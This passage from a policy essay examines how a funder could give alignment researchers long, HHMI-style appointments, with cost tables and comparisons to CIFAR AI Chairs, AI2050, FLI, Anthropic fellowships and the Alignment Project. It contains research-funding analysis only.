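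HHMI's fixed pay scale would be useful here because it prevents the best negotiators from getting the most money. The scale should rise with the market, since a salary set in 2027 could look very low by 2033. HHMI's *Funding Arrangements with Nonprofit Individual and Governmental Sources Host based Sites* bars any organisation except the host institution from employing an Investigator or paying any part of their salary. The funder could also copy this rule, to stop an AI company from topping up the pay of the people who examine its models.

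### Computing, models and assistants

A theorist needs a salary, time, and colleagues to argue with. An experimenter also needs computing power, and the amount varies greatly with the size of the models. Anthropic's fellowship for outside researchers gives each fellow about $15,000 a month for computing ($180,000 a year), almost as much as the stipend of $3,850 a week (about $200,000 a year). A senior appointee with assistants would need several times that computing budget for some projects and very little between projects.

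Fixing the computing budget for the whole term would be unwise because nobody can say what an experiment will cost in 2032. HHMI lets Investigators apply for expensive equipment separately from their core support. An alignment funder could likewise keep a shared pool of computing money and divide it each year. Appointees should also be able to save for one large experiment. HHMI lets Investigators carry forward up to $500,000 of unspent laboratory money, even during a phase-out.

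Some experiments require models that funding alone can't give researchers access to. Outsiders could repeat most of the August study, because its main target models were open ones with roughly two to seven billion parameters and Chen and colleagues published their software. They could not repeat its last experiment, because only Anthropic had the model it used, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for this early version. After training on that data, it scored 65 percent on a behavioural audit, compared with 72 percent for the released model.

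An appointee who wants to study how misalignment arises during training would often need such unfinished models. One researcher has little to offer a company in return, but a programme with 20 well-known appointees could negotiate for all of them. The programme should refuse any terms that let the company block publication. Similarly, HHMI does not let outside funders' terms interfere with its own policies unless it agrees in writing.

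Assistants cost more in alignment research than in biology. HHMI set its minimum salary for new postdoctoral researchers at $70,000 in 2023, while an Anthropic fellow's stipend comes to about $200,000 over a full year. Research agents may take over some of the coding that assistants do now, so an appointee should be free to move money between assistants and computing. Cutting assistants altogether would save money at first, but fewer people would learn to do this research, so later rounds would have fewer candidates.

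### Where an appointee would work

Appointees at a university can work with students and with colleagues in other subjects, and those with tenure would still have a job if they failed a review. But many of the best alignment researchers have no academic post, and some have no doctorate, so a programme that required a university host would exclude them.

A nonprofit research group can offer engineers, a computing cluster and colleagues who work on the same problem. It usually has its own research agenda, and the director may expect the appointee to help with it. To protect the appointee's freedom, the funder should pay the salary directly and pay the host only for space and services, as HHMI does.

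Working without a host institution is the cheapest option and suits some theorists. The programme would then have to act as employer and provide payroll, health insurance and, for foreign researchers, help with visas. Isolation is a bigger problem, because a theorist working alone can spend years on a mistake that a colleague would have noticed. Regular meetings of all the appointees, like HHMI's, would help.

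Appointees should be able to change hosts more easily than HHMI Investigators can. HHMI generally prefers an Investigator to work at a single host, and its *Laboratory Head Transfers* requires most to wait until their second term to move. Those who want to move sooner can request an early review after five years. Biologists have laboratories full of equipment and animals, in space their universities have invested in. An alignment researcher can often move with a laptop, and the nonprofit that hosts them in 2027 may not exist in 2033.

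### What 20 appointments would cost

The next table gives possible annual budgets for a theorist without a university host and an experimenter with two assistants. The experimenter's computing budget is twice what Anthropic allots to one fellow, and the other amounts are assumptions.

| Annual cost | Theorist | Experimenter |
|---|---|---|
| Salary | $220,000 | $220,000 |
| Benefits and payroll taxes | $55,000 | $55,000 |
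| Two assistants, with benefits | – | $300,000 |
| Computing and model fees | $5,000 | $360,000 |
| Space, travel and administration | $20,000 | $65,000 |
| Total | $300,000 | $1,000,000 |

Twenty appointments at $1 million a year each would cost $140 million over seven years. If 15.5 percent of appointees failed the review, as in HHMI's sample, an average of 3.1 people would fail, and funding them for two more years would add $6.2 million.

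| Annual cost per post | 20 posts for seven years | Expected phase-out | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300,000 | $42.0 million | $1.9 million | $43.9 million |
| $650,000 (ten theorists, ten experimenters) | $91.0 million | $4.0 million | $95.0 million |
| $1 million | $140.0 million | $6.2 million | $146.2 million |
| About $1.6 million (HHMI, 2024) | $220.0 million | $9.7 million | $229.7 million |

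The last row uses the roughly $11 million per Investigator that MIT (2024) reported for HHMI's latest cohort. An earlier cohort of 26 Investigators on five-year terms cost $153 million, or about $1.2 million each per year, according to the American Society for Cell Biology (ASCB). Both figures include laboratories, which most alignment researchers don't need, but one who trained large models could still spend more than a biologist.

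The phase-out is cheap on average, but a cautious funder would reserve more than the average. If all 20 appointees failed, the phase-out would cost $40 million at $1 million a year each. Renewals are the larger expense, since a second term for the 16.9 people expected to pass would cost another $118.3 million. Without that money nobody could be renewed, and the review would have no purpose.

Splitting the seven-year term into three years plus four would save little. With HHMI's failure rates of 15.5 percent at the first review and 28.3 percent at the second, and a two-year phase-out for those who fail, twenty posts would cost $143.4 million, $2.8 million less than with a single seven-year term. To save much more, a funder would have to reject far more people after three years, which would bring back the threat of early termination that the appointment is meant to remove.

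The mix of appointees affects the total far more. The $146.2 million needed for 20 posts at $1 million a year each would pay for 66 theorists at $300,000 a year each, which is probably more than a selection panel could choose with any confidence.

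## Which existing schemes come closest

No funder seems to offer alignment researchers everything that HHMI offers biologists. The closest match is probably the Canada CIFAR AI Chairs programme, which gives university researchers in all branches of AI a renewable five-year award. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), a nonprofit, runs the programme with federal money. Several well-known alignment researchers hold its chairs.

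Other programs share some features of the HHMI Investigator Program. Schmidt Sciences, the philanthropy of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, gives AI2050 fellowships for research meant to make AI beneficial by 2050. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, supports doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers. PrincInt, an alignment nonprofit, pays affiliates a salary while they pursue their own research. Outside AI, the Simons Foundation supports mathematicians and theoretical scientists as Simons Investigators, and HHMI runs the Freeman Hrabowski Scholars Program for people near the start of an independent career.

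| Scheme | Selects | Length | Renewal | Basis of review | Employer | When support ends | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HHMI Investigators | Person | 7 years | Any number of times | Work during the term | HHMI | Two-year phase-out | Private endowment |
| Freeman Hrabowski Scholars | Person | 5 years | Once, for 5 years | Progress evaluation | HHMI | Faculty post continues | Private endowment |
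| Simons Investigators | Person | 5 years | Once, for 5 years | Scientific impact | University | Faculty post continues | Private foundation |
| Canada CIFAR AI Chairs | Person | 5 years | Yes | Scientific review | University | Faculty post continues | Government; company jobs allowed |
| AI2050 fellowships | Person with a project | 3 years | Fixed term | Proposal | Existing employer | Existing job continues | Private philanthropy |
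| Open Philanthropy AI Fellowship (closed) | Doctoral student | Up to 5 years | Fixed term | Academic progress | University | Degree ends | Private philanthropy |
| FLI postdoctoral fellowships | Person | Up to 3 years | Every year | Progress report | University | No further post | Private philanthropy |
| Long-Term Future Fund grants (closed) | Mostly described work | About 1 year | New application | New proposal | Often nobody | Income stops | Private donors |
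| Anthropic fellowships | Person | About 4 months | Short fixed term | Work with mentors | Not a staff post | Possible job offer | AI company |
| PrincInt affiliates | Person, within its approach | 6 months | Possible 12 months | Review by PrincInt | PrincInt | Permanent post a long-term aim | Nonprofit |
| Alignment Project grants | Project | Set by the project | New application | Proposal | Applicant's institution | Project ends | Government, charities and AI companies |

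### Canada's AI chairs

Three national institutes, Amii in Edmonton, Mila in Montreal and the Vector Institute in Toronto, nominate candidates for the chairs. CIFAR approves them for five years, according to an evaluation by Canada's innovation ministry, ISED (2022). An international scientific committee takes part in nominations and reviews, according to a CIFAR job advertisement. Holders remain on their universities' staff.

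Researchers can spend the money on graduate students, a supplement to their salary, small equipment, and costs such as travel. At one institute, 42 percent of the money went to students and 40 percent to salary supplements between January 2019 and March 2021. Researchers could also change direction, and some moved to work on COVID-19 when the pandemic began.

In May 2026 CIFAR spent C$24 million on 42 chairs, 22 new and 20 renewed, which brought the total to 143 (Davidson, 2026, *Government of Canada and CIFAR announce $24M investment in top AI Talent*). If the money covers the full five-year term, each chair gets about C$114,000 a year (less than US$100,000), compared with about US$1.6 million a year for an HHMI Investigator. A chair can therefore only supplement a professor's job.

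Renewals are common. *Advancing AI research in Canada* (Brooks, 2025) describes a smaller round with two new chairs and ten returning ones. But neither announcement gives the number of holders CIFAR turned down for renewal, so it's hard to tell whether the review is strict.

CIFAR lists Yoshua Bengio, David Krueger, David Duvenaud and Roger Grosse among the chair holders, all of whom have worked on AI safety. Duvenaud's chair was renewed in May. Another holder, Nicolas Papernot, co-directs CIFAR's research programme for the Canadian AI Safety Institute. But the scheme reserves no share of the chairs for alignment, and the committee chooses across the whole of AI, so a safety researcher may be competing with people who use AI to discover drugs or identify insects.

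Holders also don't have to be independent of AI companies. CIFAR's list shows a company affiliation for at least 13 of them, including Grosse with Anthropic and several people with DeepMind. Some of these affiliations may be out of date. Michael Bowling's entry still mentions DeepMind, but the Edmonton office he helped to lead has closed, according to *Canada's AI research program names final batch of professors* (Hemmadi, 2026). Jeff Clune's chair was renewed in May even though he had recently co-founded Recursive Superintelligence, a start-up valued by investors at US$4 billion that is trying to build self-improving AI.

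Banning company jobs would take only a rule change, but the programme would probably lose some of its best people. Interviewees told ISED that being able to hold a joint post with industry was one of the attractions. Of the 52 chair holders who answered the ministry's survey, 39 had considered a similar job abroad, and only eight had considered no alternative. This is good evidence that they could have gone elsewhere, but weaker evidence that the chair changed their minds, because the survey doesn't include anyone who turned one down.

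The programme's main weakness compared with HHMI is its dependence on the federal budget. Castanet's *Experts warn Canada risks losing top researchers* reports that in July 2025 CIFAR and the institutes warned the government they could not recruit anyone after March 2026. Universities hire nine to 12 months ahead, so candidates for posts in 2026–27 had to decide while the programme's future was unclear. Some earlier holders had already left for xAI, ETH Zurich and MIT.

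CIFAR and the institutes had asked for another C$186 million to extend the programme to 2036, and the government took almost a year to announce its plans. It then promised money for about 70 more chairs, as McLauchlan (2026) reported in *National AI institutes get funding and talent boost from AI strategy*. CIFAR's *Statement on Canada's National AI Strategy* (2026) gives a target of nearly 200 chairs. Since 70 more chairs would bring the existing 143 to 213, some of the new money may be for replacing chairs that end.

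CIFAR's executive director told Hemmadi that there was no gap, because every current chair had funding until at least March 2027. But a holder whose term ends that month could have done excellent work for five years and still not have known until June 2026 whether there would be money for a renewal.

Canada could make the programme suit alignment researchers fairly cheaply by reserving ten of the new chairs for them. This would require only a rule change, and at the May 2026 rate the ten chairs would cost C$5.7 million over five years. By comparison, the same national strategy promised the Canadian AI Safety Institute C$50 million.

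A two-year phase-out would cost about C$229,000 for each holder who failed a review. If 15.5 percent of the 143 holders failed, as in HHMI's sample, the total would be about C$5 million per five-year cycle. Professors keep their salaries anyway, so the benefit would go mainly to their doctoral students, who could otherwise lose their funding halfway through a degree. To protect renewals from the next budget, the government would have to pay further in advance. Politicians would have to commit money that their successors might want to spend on something else, but they wouldn't need to create a new legal body, because CIFAR is already a registered charity.

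A researcher without a Canadian university post cannot hold one of these chairs, however good their work is. Opening the chairs to such researchers would require someone else to pay the part of their salary that the chair does not cover.

### AI2050 fellowships

AI2050 can fund people whom the Canadian programme can't. Schmidt Sciences (2024) announced 19 early-career fellows in March 2024. Most were assistant professors, but one was Dan Hendrycks, the executive director of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. The group also included Jacob Steinhardt, the Berkeley researcher who had advised Open Philanthropy on MIRI.

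The programme's stated purpose is to support talented individuals, but each fellow is funded for a particular project that addresses an item on a list of "Hard Problems". It therefore combines person-based and project funding. The list covers far more than alignment, and the 2023 cohort's subjects included climate and economic inequality between regions.

Schmidt Sciences extended its fellowships from two years to three for the 2025 cohort. An early-career fellow in the 2023 cohort could receive up to $300,000 over two years. In December 2024, Schmidt Sciences (2024) named 25 early-career and senior fellows who would share up to $12 million over two years, or at most $240,000 per fellow per year on average. The 28 fellows in the 2025 cohort share more than $18 million over three years, according to the Kempner Institute's *Schmidt Sciences Awards Early Career Fellowships to Michael Albergo,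 Melanie Weber* (2025). That averages at least $214,000 per fellow per year, so annual funding per fellow is about the same as for the previous cohort, or slightly less.

AI2050 would be much closer to HHMI if fellows had the right to abandon their project for a better one and a chance of renewal. The first change needs only a new rule, but renewal needs either more money or fewer new fellows. Renewing half of the 2025 cohort for another three years at the same funding rate would cost about $9 million. With no extra money, Schmidt Sciences could renew half of each cohort if it appointed about 19 new fellows a year instead of 28.

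Three years would be too soon to judge fellows by their results, but a panel could ask whether they had begun serious and uncertain work, as HHMI did in its first reviews.

Independence from AI companies is harder to assess. Schmidt Sciences is a charity, and no AI company pays for the fellowships. But Schmidt made his fortune at Google, and his AI2050 co-chair, James Manyika, became a senior Google executive in 2022. There is no sign that either has interfered with a fellow's work. Still, a fellow who planned to spend years studying the flaws in Google's models might prefer a renewal panel that neither of them appointed.

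### Long support for beginners, short support afterwards

In alignment research, the longest support has often gone to the people with the least experience. The Open Philanthropy AI Fellowship, which began in 2018 and no longer takes applicants, supported doctoral students in machine learning for up to five years. It paid tuition, some research expenses and a stipend of about $40,000 a year. FLI has offered similar terms to doctoral students who work on existential risk from AI. Its postdoctoral fellowships have paid about $80,000 a year for up to three years, subject to a satisfactory progress report each year. After that, a researcher who wanted to remain independent would usually have moved on to twelve-month grants.

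HHMI does the opposite, offering five years to early-career faculty and seven to established scientists. Funders have sensible reasons to be generous to students. Students cost little, and their universities supervise them, examine their work and stop them from continuing if they make no progress. A funder can therefore promise five years without building its own review system. It would have to do all this itself for an independent researcher.

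The result is still odd, because people face the most risk just when they have become competent. This also gives new PhDs a good reason to take a job at an AI company.

FLI's postdoctoral fellowship can last three years, which is a useful length of time, but a fellow has to pass two annual renewals to complete it. If each has a 90 percent chance of success, the chance of completing the term is 81 percent. That is just below the 83 percent needed to make exploring worthwhile in the invented two-term example, so even a lenient annual review could discourage fellows from pursuing some marginal ideas.

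FLI could remove most of this risk by promising all three years at the start and stopping early only if a fellow gave up research or committed misconduct. This would cost little, assuming that most fellows already pass. Letting the best fellows move directly into a five-year post would cost more.

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has not filled the gap. It has given individuals career development and transition grants, which pay for study or a move into a new field, but most of its research money goes to organisations. The gap widened when the Long-Term Future Fund, which had experience funding individuals, closed. Coefficient has the money for long appointments, but it would need an independent panel to judge the appointees and either an employer for them or host institutions willing to employ them.

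### Company fellowships and nonprofit posts

Anthropic's fellowship provides more money per month than most independent grants, but only for about four months. A fellow would get about $127,000 in total, roughly half of it for computing. Anthropic staff act as mentors, and a fellow who does well may later get a job there. The fellowship is a good way for a company and a researcher to find out whether they suit each other, but it is not much use for a problem that takes three years.

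In 2023, OpenAI announced a longer fellowship, which offered graduate students $150,000 for one year, half as a stipend and half for computing. Either company could afford to extend its fellowships to seven years, but the fellows still wouldn't be independent, because the company that picked them would also decide whether to renew their fellowships.

To solve that problem, the company would have to hand the money and the decisions to a separate body. OpenAI has partly done this with its grant to the Alignment Project. The UK AI Security Institute runs the selection, and OpenAI says a charity, Renaissance Philanthropy, helps administer the grant. A long-term scheme could use the same arrangement, so even here a new legal body might not be necessary. The scheme would need a binding rule to prevent the company from withdrawing funding from a serving appointee.

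Nonprofits are further from the companies but usually have less money to promise. PrincInt pays its affiliates $6,000 to $10,000 a month, or more for exceptional candidates, according to an unofficial copy of its *Affiliate Program*. The first appointment usually lasts six months and can lead to another twelve after a review. In exceptional cases, the first offer is for twelve months.

Affiliates largely direct their own work, and PrincInt offers them research advice, engineering help, quarterly retreats and sometimes an office. It hopes eventually to provide permanent positions. In these respects the scheme resembles a small and very short HHMI appointment. But PrincInt wants research that fits its own approach, so an affiliate who came to doubt that approach might have trouble getting an extension. PrincInt could adopt a rule protecting affiliates who change direction at no cost, but five-year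 contracts would need a funder willing to commit for that long.

An ordinary salaried job at an alignment nonprofit has no fixed end and may well outlast a fellowship. Its weakness as a substitute for an HHMI appointment is that a manager decides whether the researcher stays. In an online discussion about giving institutes a block of money instead of funding each scientist separately, one participant asked how this differed from a long grant, since somebody still had to decide when to dismiss a researcher. Another answered that under block funding the researcher's manager decides, with advice from colleagues.

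That is an advantage if the manager follows the work more closely than an outside panel could, but not if the researcher has just found a flaw in an agenda the manager wants to complete. A nonprofit could reserve a few posts for people who choose their own research, and ask outsiders to review them. This would need only new rules, but it would be difficult for a small organisation whose donors expect it to deliver what it described in its last application.

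### The Alignment Project's first round

The Alignment Project funds described pieces of work, which is almost the reverse of HHMI's practice of funding people. It received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The UK AI Security Institute assessed all of them for relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the capability of the team, so only one of the five criteria was about the applicants. It then invited 101 to submit full proposals.

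Before shortlisted applicants submitted full proposals, the institute's staff worked with them on their budgets, plans and theory of change (how the research would reduce risk). Expert reviewers and a moderation board then assessed the full proposals in depth, and 60 projects received money. At most one in eight applicants was shortlisted, and about three in five of those were funded, for an overall success rate of 7.5 percent or less. The 2024 HHMI round accepted fewer than 3 percent.

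This coaching probably helped people who had never written an alignment proposal. It also let the institute's ideas about promising research influence the outcome twice, first through the shortlist and then through the advice. Applicants who wanted the money had little reason to ignore the staff's suggestions.

The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* reports grants ranging from £50,000 to £1 million. The 60 projects share £27 million, an average of about £450,000 ($600,000) each. That would pay for a theorist's appointment for two years on the previous section's budget. Some grantees also get computing resources and an expert from the institute to discuss problems with.

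Project grants are clearly better than appointments for bringing in accomplished researchers from other fields. The grantees include the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, who are applying the theory of incentives to the control of AI systems, and the Stanford researchers Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli, who want to make the outcome of AI training more predictable. If a panel had asked them for their five best contributions to alignment, they might have had few to list. It would be reckless to give a distinguished economist a seven-year appointment based on a first idea about AI, but reasonable to fund a project that tests the idea.

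The two kinds of funding could also work in sequence. The Alignment Project's 60 grants could serve as a first screening, as NIH grants did for HHMI. By the time the Alignment Project's grants end, dozens of people whom experts have already assessed once will have produced results, and a few of them could then apply for long appointments.

When the institute announced these grants, it said the next round would open in the summer. It now says on its website that a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, although it expects to offer other academic grants. A grantee who was counting on a second round will need another plan. The backers could address this by setting aside money for renewals and awarding those renewals on results. They would need no new legal body, because the institute already has the staff and reviewers, but they would have to commit money for longer than governments and companies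 usually like.

### Two models from other fields

A long award in a theoretical subject can cost little when a university already pays the salary. The Simons Foundation has given each Simons Investigator about $100,000 a year for research for five years, renewable for another five after an evaluation of their scientific impact. At that rate, 20 people would cost $10 million over the first five years, compared with $30 million for 20 of the $300,000-a-year theorist posts.

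A modest ten-year award would suit professors such as those the Alignment Project has funded. They have secure jobs and could return to economics or physics when their grants run out. The award might persuade them to keep some of their time for alignment and to take on students who would otherwise choose another subject. Existing charities could pay it to universities as an ordinary research gift.

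The Simons model doesn't include a salary, so it wouldn't help an alignment theorist who has no academic post. Paying that person properly costs about three times as much and requires an employer. A funder with only a few million dollars could reasonably start with professors, but it should expect them to spend part of their time on teaching and other research.

The Freeman Hrabowski Scholars Program is a better model for younger people who need a full salary. HHMI employs Scholars on much the same terms as Investigators, but for at most ten years, with an evaluation at the midpoint.

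Under HHMI's new eligibility rules, which start in 2026, scientists can apply from two years before they look for their first tenure-track job until seven years after starting one. Those who are still postdoctoral researchers when HHMI selects them begin as Hanna Gray Fellows. HHMI thus promises them support before they have a laboratory or know which university will provide it, and the support continues when they move to the new job.

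HHMI begins to accept applications for its Investigator posts at the same point, seven years after the first independent faculty post, so the two programmes now cover almost a whole scientific career. An alignment funder that copied only the Investigator Program would start with the later part, for which the field has few candidates. Under the Scholars rules, it could instead choose from people in their first years of independent work, including some about to finish a doctorate or a training programme. A ten-year limit would also make the commitment easier to budget for.

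A mistaken appointment would also cost the funder less. A Scholar who fails the midpoint evaluation has had five years, whereas an Investigator who fails the first review gets nine, including the phase-out. But younger candidates have shorter records, so the funder would make more mistakes, and the midpoint evaluation would have to remove people who aren't doing well. HHMI's programme began in 2022 and hasn't reached its first midpoint evaluations, so it isn't yet known how strict they will be.

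An alignment version would have to drop HHMI's rule that Scholars must come from eligible institutions. It would also need an organisation that can employ people for ten years, which is harder than sending a grant each year.

### Published proposals

Nobody seems to have published a proposal to employ alignment researchers on terms modelled on HHMI's. The closest suggestions each include only some of those terms. *Alignment Fellowship* included research freedom but no review, and only two years of support.

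Another proposal resembles HHMI's arrangement with host institutions. It addresses the difficulty of getting university posts for people who study existential risk. Universities can afford few researchers, seldom choose them for their likely contribution to humanity's long-term safety, and give the successful ones a lot of work other than research. Under the proposal, a charity connected with effective altruism would make agreements with university departments and take a leading part in hiring. The appointee would have the standing and colleagues that a university offers, with fewer of the usual duties. A department might well object to letting an outside body choose its staff. HHMI avoids most of that conflict by choosing people who already have faculty posts.

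A third proposal, from 2022, was to recruit some of the world's best mathematicians and engineers to work on alignment for a period such as a year, at salaries comparable to those of top athletes and musicians. They would get help from leading alignment researchers, links to prestigious universities and, if they wanted it, the use of a retreat house. Pay would not depend on results, so the scheme would fully tolerate failure, but a year is very little time for even a gifted newcomer to the subject. The salaries would also attract people who mainly wanted the money, and there would be no later review to discourage them.

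Before publishing, the proposer approached people and organisations that could have started such a scheme. By March 2023, none had agreed to run it or had similar plans. Money was short then, a few months after FTX collapsed, so the refusals are weak evidence of how funders would respond today. But the proposer was looking for someone to run the scheme as well as someone to fund it, and more money would not by itself produce a willing employer. The easiest candidates would be a university or a charity that already has a payroll, provided that the appointees did not have to answer to its research director.
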